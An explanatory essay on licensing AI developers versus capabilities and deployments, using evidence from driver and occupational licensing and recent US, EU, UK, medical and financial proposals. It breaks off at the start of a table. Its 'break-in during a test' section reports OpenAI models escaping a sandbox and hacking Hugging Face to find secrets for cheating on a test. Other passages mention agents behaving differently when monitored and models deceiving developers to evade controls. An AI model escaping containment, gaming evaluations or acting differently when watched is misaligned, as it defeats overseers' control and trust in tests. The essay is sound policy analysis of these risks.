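# Licensing AI capabilities rather than developers, and what the evidence on licensing predicts

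## What a licence is and what it can be attached to

A licence is permission that the law requires before an act, and that an authority can refuse, limit or withdraw. Doctors need one to practise, banks need one to take deposits, and people need one to drive. Governments are now deciding whether artificial intelligence (AI) should need one too, and what it would cover. One proposal would require companies to have a licence to build or release a powerful AI model. Another would require AI systems to have a licence for particular jobs, such as renewing a prescription or moving a customer's money. Critics of both would rather require no permission and deal with harm in other ways.

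Direct evidence on AI licences is limited so far because few exist. But researchers have spent decades measuring what happened when states licensed young drivers in stages and licensed occupations from medicine to hairdressing. Applying those findings to AI requires some care about what a licence is, what it attaches to and how it might work.

### Licences and their neighbours

The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as the National Archives publishes it, defines "license" broadly enough to include a permit, a charter, an approval or even a registration. "Licensing" covers refusing, suspending and attaching conditions as well as granting. That breadth suits a statute about agency procedure, but it hides the distinction that matters most for policy, which is whether an official can refuse an application.

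An official can refuse a licence but not a registration. Anyone who opens a café in England must register with the local council at least 28 days before trading, but according to the Food Standards Agency registration is free and the council cannot refuse it. Blaby District Council, in *Register a Food Business*, warns that running an unregistered food business can bring a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Registration gives the state a list of names and addresses, so that inspectors know where to go. The European Union's register of high-risk AI systems works the same way. It records that a system exists and who provides it, but, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, nothing ties the system's behaviour in operation to that record, and the register does not cover AI systems outside the listed high-risk uses.

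Certification involves a test, but it is voluntary. An American medical assistant can earn the title Certified Medical Assistant from a professional association, but a colleague without the title may do the same work. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives this example and warns that labels can mislead. A "certified nurse aide" must hold the credential before working in a federally regulated nursing facility, so that certificate is really a licence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 21.6% of employed people in the US held a licence and another 2.5% held only a certification. Computer and mathematical jobs were the only group in which more people held only a certification (6.9%) than held a licence (6.4%), so most people who write software come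 from a field where licences are uncommon.

A requirement to carry insurance leaves the judgement to a private company. Most countries require car owners to buy cover against injuring other people, and an insurer decides what each owner pays. Tradespeople can face similar requirements. A 2015 White House report, quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, listed "bonding and insurance" among the lighter alternatives to an occupational licence.

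Liability requires nothing in advance. A toaster maker needs no permission to sell toasters but can be sued if one burns down a kitchen. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares how industries combine liability with prior approval. Ordinary products are regulated mainly through liability, with little prior approval. Drugs go through long clinical trials and then face few liability claims. Aircraft fall somewhere in between. The Boeing 737 MAX won approval after less than two years of tests, while the average drug takes twelve years from pre-clinical testing to approval. The paper also treats the power to order a product off the market as a separate tool, which a government can hold without requiring permission to sell. A licence normally combines a check beforehand with the threat of withdrawal afterwards.

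### What the permission covers

A licence can attach to a person, a firm, a product or an activity. A medical licence belongs to the doctor, who keeps it through any change of employer. In 1889 the US Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's power to require physicians to hold one. A bank's licence belongs to the firm, which keeps it after the employees who helped to win it have left. Drug approval applies to the product, whoever prescribes it. Pilots need a separate permission, the instrument rating, to fly by instruments, for example in cloud with no view of the ground.

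Other licences attach to a place or a condition of use. A graduated driving licence, for example, lifts its limits in stages, and the middle stage restricts driving after dark. *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* reports that every US state had adopted some form of graduated licence for teenagers by 2012.

Many activities need several of these at once. For an airliner to land in fog, the airline needs an operating certificate, the aircraft type needs its own approval, the pilots need licences and instrument ratings, and landing in very poor visibility needs a further authorisation. Each covers a fault that the others would miss. Skilled pilots can't fully make up for a badly designed control system, and a well-designed aircraft can still be unsafe if the airline skips maintenance. So a regulator can license both the company and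 the activity, though each extra licence takes time and money and gives an official one more thing to check.

### Four ways to reduce harm

A licence could reduce harm by keeping out people or firms who would do damage, or by leading those who get one to train or invest in safety. It could also limit how often people are exposed to the danger, or deter holders from causing harm because they could lose the licence. We would expect each mechanism to produce a different pattern in the data.

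| Mechanism | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping out bad entrants | Fewer entrants, who do less harm per job from their first day | The conduct of anyone who would have passed anyway |
| Inducing training or investment | The same people do less harm per job, and the gain lasts after restrictions end | The amount of activity, apart from people whom the cost deters |
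| Limiting exposure | Less of the dangerous activity, and less total harm | Harm per hour or per mile under the same conditions |
| Threat of withdrawal | Less harm where violations are likely to come to light, among old holders as well as new | Conduct where nobody is looking |

These are hard to separate in practice because police crash reports don't record how many miles teenagers drive, so a fall in crashes could mean better driving or simply less of it. In *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010) compared crashes between two teenagers with crashes between a teenager and an adult, using reports from 12 states between 1990 and 2005. If half the teenagers leave the road, crashes between two teenagers should fall to about a quarter, since both drivers have to be there, and crashes between a teenager and an adult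 should fall to about half. If the same teenagers stay on the road but make half as many mistakes, crashes between two teenagers should fall only to about half, and mixed crashes should fall by less than that, because adults still cause some of them. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway found that graduated licensing had cut the amount teenagers drove, mostly at night, but had not improved how they drove, either at the time or in later years.

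The threat of withdrawal may also affect what firms do before they enter the market. Henry and colleagues model a regulator who tracks *q*, the probability that a product is good for society. Ideally, testing continues while *q* lies between a lower cut-off, where the firm gives up, and an upper one, where it launches the product. Evidence keeps arriving after launch, and the product comes off the market if *q* falls below a third cut-off. An unregulated firm in this model earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so it launches at once and never withdraws. If the regulator's only power is to order withdrawal, and testing is cheap enough, the firm has a reason to test before launch, because stronger initial evidence delays removal. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at a related scheme for AI, in which a regulator chooses between immediate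 release and a closed trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

### AI agents and who stands behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines rather than only answering questions. OpenAI released Operator, an early agent for consumers, in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes it ordering groceries and booking flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

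An agent's autonomy level is how far it may act without a person approving each action. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, who shares the work with the agent; a consultant, who gives it preferences and direction; and an approver, who steps in only to clear a blockage or sign off a consequential action. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can read the logs and hit an emergency switch but has no other control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use six levels adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. A regulator would have to choose one scale, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three bases for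 measuring autonomy: how the agent performs its tasks, what role it plays, and what role remains for the user.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can stop and ask before every action, and a simple one whose only tool is a calculator can run unattended. If they are right, a licence could limit an agent's autonomy without requiring a weaker model.

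Several organisations usually stand between a model and the people it affects. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, follow the EU's AI Act in distinguishing the developer of a general-purpose model, the provider who builds a system on it, and the deployer who puts that system to use. Last come the users, who are the deployer's customers or staff. The developer understands the model best, and some safeguards work best when the developer applies them. For example, having the developer stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every downstream firm to do it. But the developer can't foresee every risk that comes from using particular tools in a particular setting.

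Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run one in an office, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave staff discounts when they asked. A second attempt in Anthropic's own offices, with better models and better oversight, went much better. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. One vending machine is weak evidence, and models have improved a great deal since. Even so, a licence based only on the developer could not have reflected the difference between the two offices.

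### One agent that pays bills

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model. A start-up uses it to build an agent that reads a household's email, finds the invoices and pays them. A bank offers the agent to its customers, and one of them switches it on.

A developer licence allows a company to build or release AI models. The developer would need it before the start-up saw the model. The examiner would probably ask about dangers like those in the EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and would not ask about household bills.

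A capability licence is a licence for an AI system to perform a defined function at a stated level of autonomy. The start-up might get one for an agent that can pay up to $500 without asking to any company the customer has paid before, but must seek approval for any other payment. An examiner could test the agent with forged invoices and altered account numbers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. The same distinction applies here, so an agent that only lists what is due might need no licence. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests a similar idea, a digital version of occupational licensing for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure.

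A deployment licence is a licence to use an AI system in a named setting, for named users and under stated conditions. The bank would hold this licence, which might cover adult customers with ordinary household accounts, on condition that the bank caps monthly payments, keeps a full log and runs a phone line whose staff can reverse mistakes. The regulator could refuse to license the same agent for company payrolls, or for customers with dementia, who might approve whatever appears on the screen. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes similar limits on agents, varying by industry or application.

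Function and setting are hard to separate in practice. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that covers both. An outside body would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of these could require renewal. The certificate would be a licence if the law required it. Renewal could become a burden, because the start-up might have to renew its agent's certificate whenever the developer updates the model, even if the start-up has changed nothing itself.

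Nebraska's rules for human occupations, which the National Governors Association quotes, favour a licence where the potential harm is serious, where practitioners work with great independence, where the scope of practice (the list of tasks that members of a licensed occupation may perform) is easy to define, and where ordinary people don't do the tasks for themselves. An AI agent at a high autonomy level meets the independence criterion. Paying bills is easy to define, but people commonly do it for themselves. The general-purpose model underlying the agent has no definable scope of practice, so a developer licence can't look much like a doctor's.

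### Where the positions divide

The argument over AI licences is partly about values, such as how much delay a safer product is worth, but much of it is about facts, such as whether licences reduce harm or mainly reduce the number of people who provide a service. How licences reduce harm matters as much as how much they reduce it. If a licence works only by limiting exposure, people avoid an AI system's mistakes by going without the system, and whether they are better off depends on what they use instead.

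People also disagree about whether tests predict how agents will behave. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which an evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds more and more human help until the agent reaches a pass mark. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. This measures what the agent can do unaided, but a cap on autonomy requires evidence that the agent will stop and ask when it could have carried on.

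Some violations are also harder to detect than others. The bank in the example would notice a missing $10,000, but it might not notice that a customer was running a small firm's payroll through a household account, or that most customers approve every request without reading it, which makes an approver little different in practice from an observer. Providers can blur the boundary too. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms, and a disclaimer alone is not enough where such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

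Finally, the firms that know enough to design a licensing test are often the ones that want the licence. Henry and colleagues note that since 2005, US aviation regulation has left the testing and certification of many aircraft elements to the industry. The industry's expertise is a good reason to do this, but it also risks regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. For example, a start-up that already holds a bill-paying licence would have an incentive to support a harder test for the next applicant.

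## The case for licensing developers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards. Both companies would have needed a licence. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, quotes Altman in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) and suspects that protection from competitors was part of the appeal.

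Markus Anderljung and colleagues published a fuller argument that July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why the most capable models, which they called frontier models, need their own rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities spread to other people. They wanted safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards, with licences as one option. The spread of abilities is probably the best reason to check beforehand, because fining a developer doesn't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

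### Why the company and not the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on large AI developers rather than on models or uses, which both change too fast for a statute to define.

A rule about models has to state which ones it covers, usually by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better answers by working on a problem for longer before it replies. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

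Even a company that wants to comply may not know how much computing counts toward its training total. It may be unsure whether to include the computing that produced its synthetic training data, how to count a training run that crashed and restarted from a saved copy, or whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature could answer these questions, but they expect different states to answer them differently and companies to aim for just under the threshold.

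If a legislature instead regulated models that show dangerous abilities, such as deceiving their developers, a company could avoid the rules by not looking for those abilities. The public currently depends on companies to look for them.

Companies change more slowly than AI capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Regulating companies can also address risks that have little to do with any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

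American regulators already supervise many banks and insurers as firms, but they approve drugs one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to when the risk can change. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does later, but a safe bank product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. They think AI is more like banking because developers have to keep defending their systems against new attacks, and a fault in one model can spread if the company uses that model to build or monitor others.

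Ball and Ramakrishnan make only half of a case for licences, because they argue about whom to supervise but take no position on whether those firms should need permission. The options they list range from disclosure, the only one they call prudent, to something like nuclear regulation, with operating licences for each site and continuous inspection. They also admit that nobody agrees on how to measure the risks. This is a bigger problem for licensing than for disclosure, because an examiner needs a standard to refuse an application.

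### The trouble with licensing one use at a time

Supporters of developer licences have a strong objection to capability licences: one general-purpose model can serve thousands of uses. Legislators would have to foresee the dangerous ones, including some that don't exist yet, and describe them precisely enough for regulators to enforce the rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the difficulty with Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments, rather than licences, for AI systems whose decisions materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. But it defined "decision" so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, since the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A capability licence with an equally loose definition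 would be worse, because the business would have to wait for approval before posting. Supporters of capability licences reply that a short list of high-stakes functions would avoid this problem.

A short list would still miss abilities that become dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer has one model that works very well as an autonomous agent but has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. An examiner who tested each separately might pass both, although together they could do serious harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan use this example against rules about models, but it applies equally to licences for single functions. Only someone looking at the whole company would be likely to notice that it had both models.

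Applicants for a capability licence may also be unable to find important faults in the underlying model. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive its users, neither the start-up that builds a bill-paying agent on it nor the bank that offers the agent is likely to discover this. The developer has a better chance, although it may fail too.

### A break-in during a test

Harm can also occur before there is any deployment to license. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said that the intruder was a combination of two of its own models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack*, 2026).

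OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them. The Associated Press's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that the models got onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

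A deployment licence would not have applied, because this test involved no customers and no deployment outside OpenAI, and one of the models was not on the market. A licence for GPT-5.6 Sol would have governed what customers could do with it, not how OpenAI's staff tested it. A capability licence for hacking would not have fitted well either, because the regulator would need the results of a test like this one to decide whether to grant it. A government could license the testing itself, but the developer would hold that licence and its conditions would concern the developer's security, so it would in effect be a developer licence.

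It is less clear that a developer licence would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI is one of the best-resourced AI companies and would almost certainly have held one, so keeping out bad entrants would not have helped. Any benefit would have had to come from the licence's conditions, such as an outside inspection of the sandbox before anyone reduced the safeguards, or from OpenAI's fear of losing the licence. An inspector might, like OpenAI, have wrongly believed that the sandbox was secure.

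Experts disagreed about whom or what to blame. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and that talk of a rogue AI deflected some of the blame from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought the attack showed more autonomy than any earlier cyber operation using a language model. On either view, only OpenAI could have stopped the attack before it reached systems outside the company. This is the strongest argument for regulating developers directly.

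### The law in December 2026

None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to get permission. The federal proposals go further and would let officials stop a model, but they would not make every developer wait for approval.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement or power | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report serious incidents | Disclosure |
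| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a statement of who owns the company | Disclosure and registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and audit |
| Federal executive order | Signed June 2026 | Asks companies to share models for evaluation before wider release | Voluntary |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Introduced July 2026 | Build in a "kill switch"; obey emergency shutdown orders | Power to shut down |
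| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Design products to prevent catastrophe; obey orders not to release | Power to block |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three state laws together as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of the three, Illinois's law requires the most outside checking. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. But an auditor reports on a company and cannot refuse it permission to operate.

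New York's law looks most like a licence, but it only requires registration, since developers don't have to pass a safety test. Its section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a share of the costs. The statement contains little more than the company's names, addresses and major owners, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

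California's law covers some of what happens inside a company. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those risks. But a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most of the incidents that a developer must report involve death, injury or harm on that scale. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

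California's first AI safety law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, considers a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

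Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill within days of OpenAI's announcement. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The threat could influence what firms do beforehand, as with the withdrawal power that Henry and colleagues modelled.

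The Senate draft would let the government intervene earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could block certain models before release and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the senators had not published the text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

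The main difference between a licence and a power to block is that a developer that needs a licence cannot go ahead if the regulator does nothing. If the agency has too few staff, a licence would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, while a power to block would let both through.

The federal government has already used export controls to stop a release once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, Roll Call reports. Officials can evidently act quickly against a single developer, but this order also cut off users it was not aimed at.

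### Small firms and new powers

A spending threshold has the advantage of sparing small companies, but it relies on dangerous models being expensive to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own example of o1-mini gives us reason to doubt that they will stay expensive. If small models can match large ones, a company might one day build something dangerous for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. California's legislators similarly acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

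The risk that a large company would split into small ones to avoid licensing is a lesser worry. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Under SB 53, affiliates' revenue already counts toward whether a developer is large.

Foreign and open models are harder to deal with. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and Brookings compares the likely result to pirate radio, which the Federal Communications Commission has never managed to eliminate. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agent. A US developer licence might not have covered that model's developer, and a ban on downloading the model would have deprived Hugging Face of a useful tool.

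Developer licences also don't cover what other companies do with a model after its release. The start-up with the bill-paying agent could raise the agent's limit from $500 to $50,000, or connect it to a company's payroll, without the developer changing anything. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when agents operate in the real world. A regulator that supervises the developer as a company avoids some of the problems of defining a model, but it doesn't learn what the start-up has connected to the model.

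Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model, but they expect frontier companies to build and control most of the widely used ones, at least for the foreseeable future. If they are right, a developer licence could cover much of the danger from agents as well as from models. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator and ran the agent, so one licence could have covered both. The bill-paying agent involves a developer, a start-up and a bank, and a developer licence would cover only the developer.

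## The case for licensing capabilities and deployments

Most ways the bill-paying agent could hurt someone depend on choices its developer never makes. If the start-up only lets the agent list what is due, a mistake wastes a few minutes. If the agent can pay up to $500 without asking, the same mistake can cost $500. If the bank connects it to a company's payroll, hundreds of people might miss their wages. The model is the same in each case, so only a capability or deployment licence can distinguish between these uses.

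A narrow permission is also easier to test, because an AI agent can be compared with the people who already do the job. A bank can count how many forged invoices its clerks pay, then require an agent to do better. No comparable figure shows whether a model is safe in general. Medical boards and financial regulators know roughly what competent work looks like in their fields, so a government could start with them rather than create the new agency Altman proposed.

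Regulators can widen or withdraw a narrow licence without banning the model. If they withdrew a licence to make payments, people could still use the same model to draft letters. The export controls on Fable 5, by contrast, cut off even people who used it for harmless work. Narrow licences should make regulators more willing to act on modest evidence, though companies would have to apply separately for each function.

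A narrow licence can still bring large benefits. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, the researcher Alon Bergman argues that AI tools for existing clinicians cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the clinicians' time remains the limit. He thinks only systems that handle "a defined slice of care" with little or no supervision would add capacity. These systems would pass anything serious or unfamiliar to a human.

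### Occupational licences for software

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh suggest a digital version of occupational licensing because markets may not work efficiently without it. Agents would need specialised training for their field. They might also have to do business only on approved platforms, where others could monitor them.

Hadfield and Koh doubt that contracts and lawsuits would be enough on their own. A developer can't specify everything it wants from an agent, just as an employer can't put every duty in a contract, so the agent may pursue something that nobody quite intended. Suing afterwards is also difficult, because courts rarely hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor control, and someone who tells an agent to make $1 million may be unable to foresee or control how it does so.

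The comparison with human occupations is weak because software can run in many places at once. A hairdresser's licence covers one person, whose mistakes don't coincide with those of every other hairdresser. An agent's licence would cover thousands of copies that may all make the same mistake at the same time. Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. An agent's licence therefore needs to limit how much all the copies can do together.

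*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes limiting an agent's dispositions as well as its tasks. The paper divides agency into three traits: rigidity (how firmly a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independence (how far it proceeds without human guidance), and persistence (how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles). The limits would vary by industry. An agent in critical infrastructure might be required to have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, while a research assistant could have more independence.

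To measure a trait such as independence, researchers would train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the trait from the model's internal activity. To adjust the trait, the system would replace *h*, the model's internal state at some layer, with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction associated with the trait. A controller would vary α until the probe's reading matched the permitted level. Examiners would check under hostile conditions that the agent stayed within its limit.

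The paper reports no experiments, so we don't know whether this would work. It would also need access to the model's internals, so a start-up that rents a closed model couldn't install the probes itself. Even this limit on a particular use would depend on the developer's cooperation.

### Two designs for medicine

Medicine has the most concrete proposals. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. It defines licensure as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", as distinct from a licence to practise medicine (footnote quoted by Azra Bihorac, a physician, in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*, 2026). A system would need evidence to gain authorization and good performance to keep it. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may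 perform, in what situations, and who is accountable (Vaidya, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, 2026).

This is a capability licence under another name. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, published in November, gives the answer "Not AI". The AMA objects specifically to treating software as a member of the profession.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started, makes a much more detailed proposal in *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would license companies to provide clinical services through AI, then limit each company according to what its system does and how ill the patient is. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

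The bill defines four roles:

- An informational system provides facts without suggesting a particular action.
- An advisory system analyses a patient's data and suggests diagnoses or treatments, but a person decides what to do.
- A supervised autonomous system carries out a diagnosis or treatment under a licensed clinician who can intervene.
- A fully autonomous system can diagnose, treat, prescribe or decide how urgently a patient needs care, without a human supervising each case.

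Whether a given role needs a licence depends on the patient's condition. The bill distinguishes between preventive care, chronic or non-critical conditions, and emergencies. The category depends on what was reasonably apparent at the time, so a company would not break the rules merely because what looked like heartburn turned out to be a heart attack.

| Condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
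|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | L1 | L2 | L3 |

The state attaches the codes, called "autonomy modifiers", to the company's licence. L1 covers advice in emergencies, L2 supervised action and L3 independent action. L0 is for exempt systems whose companies want a licence anyway, for instance to bill for the service separately. Companies with L2 or L3 can order tests and prescribe drugs, except controlled substances, within their approved scope. To move from L2 to L3, a company must show that its system performs at least as well as humans.

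The L1 licence has a drafting problem. The bill defines advisory AI as AI that informs a person's judgement without replacing it, but requires an L1 licence only when people rely on the advice as a replacement for their judgement. Read literally, the bill would require an L1 licence for almost nothing. Under the Iowa bill, a clinician or user was at least expected to review each suggestion for each patient. Under the later model bill, they are expected only "to determine how to proceed". It is hard to say when advice has become a decision, which is a problem for any licence that depends on autonomy levels.

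### Two years on probation

Every new company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years. During that time the state could restrict the service to certain counties or named conditions, cap the number of patients, or require physicians to review a set number of cases before the system acted alone. The company would get a full licence if its results were at least as good as those of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty, and it could apply early if it had clearly met the benchmarks. After that it would have to report on its performance every year, and the state could suspend the licence if safety got worse.

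These are sensible ways to limit exposure while evidence accumulates, but one exception weakens them. Despite any cap on location or patient numbers, a company could treat any consenting patient in the state who belonged to one of six "high-need" groups and had a physician's referral or attestation. The groups include people with several chronic conditions, people who live in areas short of health workers, and anyone who can't see a suitable clinician soon enough. Many of the people most likely to use an AI doctor would qualify. The exception is humane, since these patients may otherwise get no care, but it might let a company with a cap of 500 patients treat far more.

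The bill also gives the state 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the company's data collection needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company can get a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it meets the requirements. If the agency were understaffed, the bill would therefore work more like a power to block than like a licence.

Bihorac argues in Nonalgorithmic that the AMA would license a function while the Cicero bill would license AI as a provider. The distinction is right but slightly overstated, because the bill also limits the provider by function. A company holds the licence, and one approved for supervised diabetes care could not start diagnosing strokes on its own. The bill therefore combines capability and deployment licensing. It does not license developers, because it exempts anyone who only builds or owns a model.

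The two designs differ more on who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose an AI system renews a prescription and overlooks signs of kidney damage. Under the Cicero bill, the company has a provider-patient relationship with the patient, carries malpractice insurance and can be sued. During the provisional period, the bill caps damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. The company must name a physician as medical director, who is not automatically liable for what the system does. The AMA's liability brief instead makes developers responsible for the design, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

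Bihorac objects to the bill because a board can question and discipline a doctor but can only fine a company or take away its licence, while software makes the actual decision. That is a real loss, but the injured patient at least knows which company to sue. Under the AMA's approach, the patient could have to work out whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor was at fault.

### When an agent starts to move money

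Finance already has licences that attach to activities, and British regulators are beginning to apply them to agents. On 24 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that the important change comes when an agent stops giving information and starts acting. If the agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the company behind it must work out which of those activities need FCA authorisation.

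A company could not avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider or by starting small. The FCA expects some products to need authorisation at launch and others to need it later as they develop. An app that compares savings accounts, for example, might not need it until an update lets the app move the customer's money. The FCA also thinks that the personal context a language model carries can make the legal questions harder, presumably because advice from an agent that knows your debts looks more personal than the same advice on a website.

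So in Britain, the start-up behind the bill-paying agent would have to consider whether it needed authorisation, even though the bank was already authorised. The bank would remain fully responsible for its own use of the agent. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA has since told firms that agents need clear limits, with examples of good and poor practice.

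The statement applies existing law rather than creating a new licence for AI, so the FCA can act now, but much of that law assumes that a person is making the payment. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the required customer identity checks suit payments that a human starts, but fit poorly when an agent makes many payments on someone's behalf. It also reports that the Treasury has acknowledged that the payment rules may hold agents back and has opened a consultation on modernising them.

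### An invented licence for a payment agent

The licence below is an invented example that combines a capability licence for the start-up with a deployment licence for the bank.

| Subject | Terms of the invented licence |
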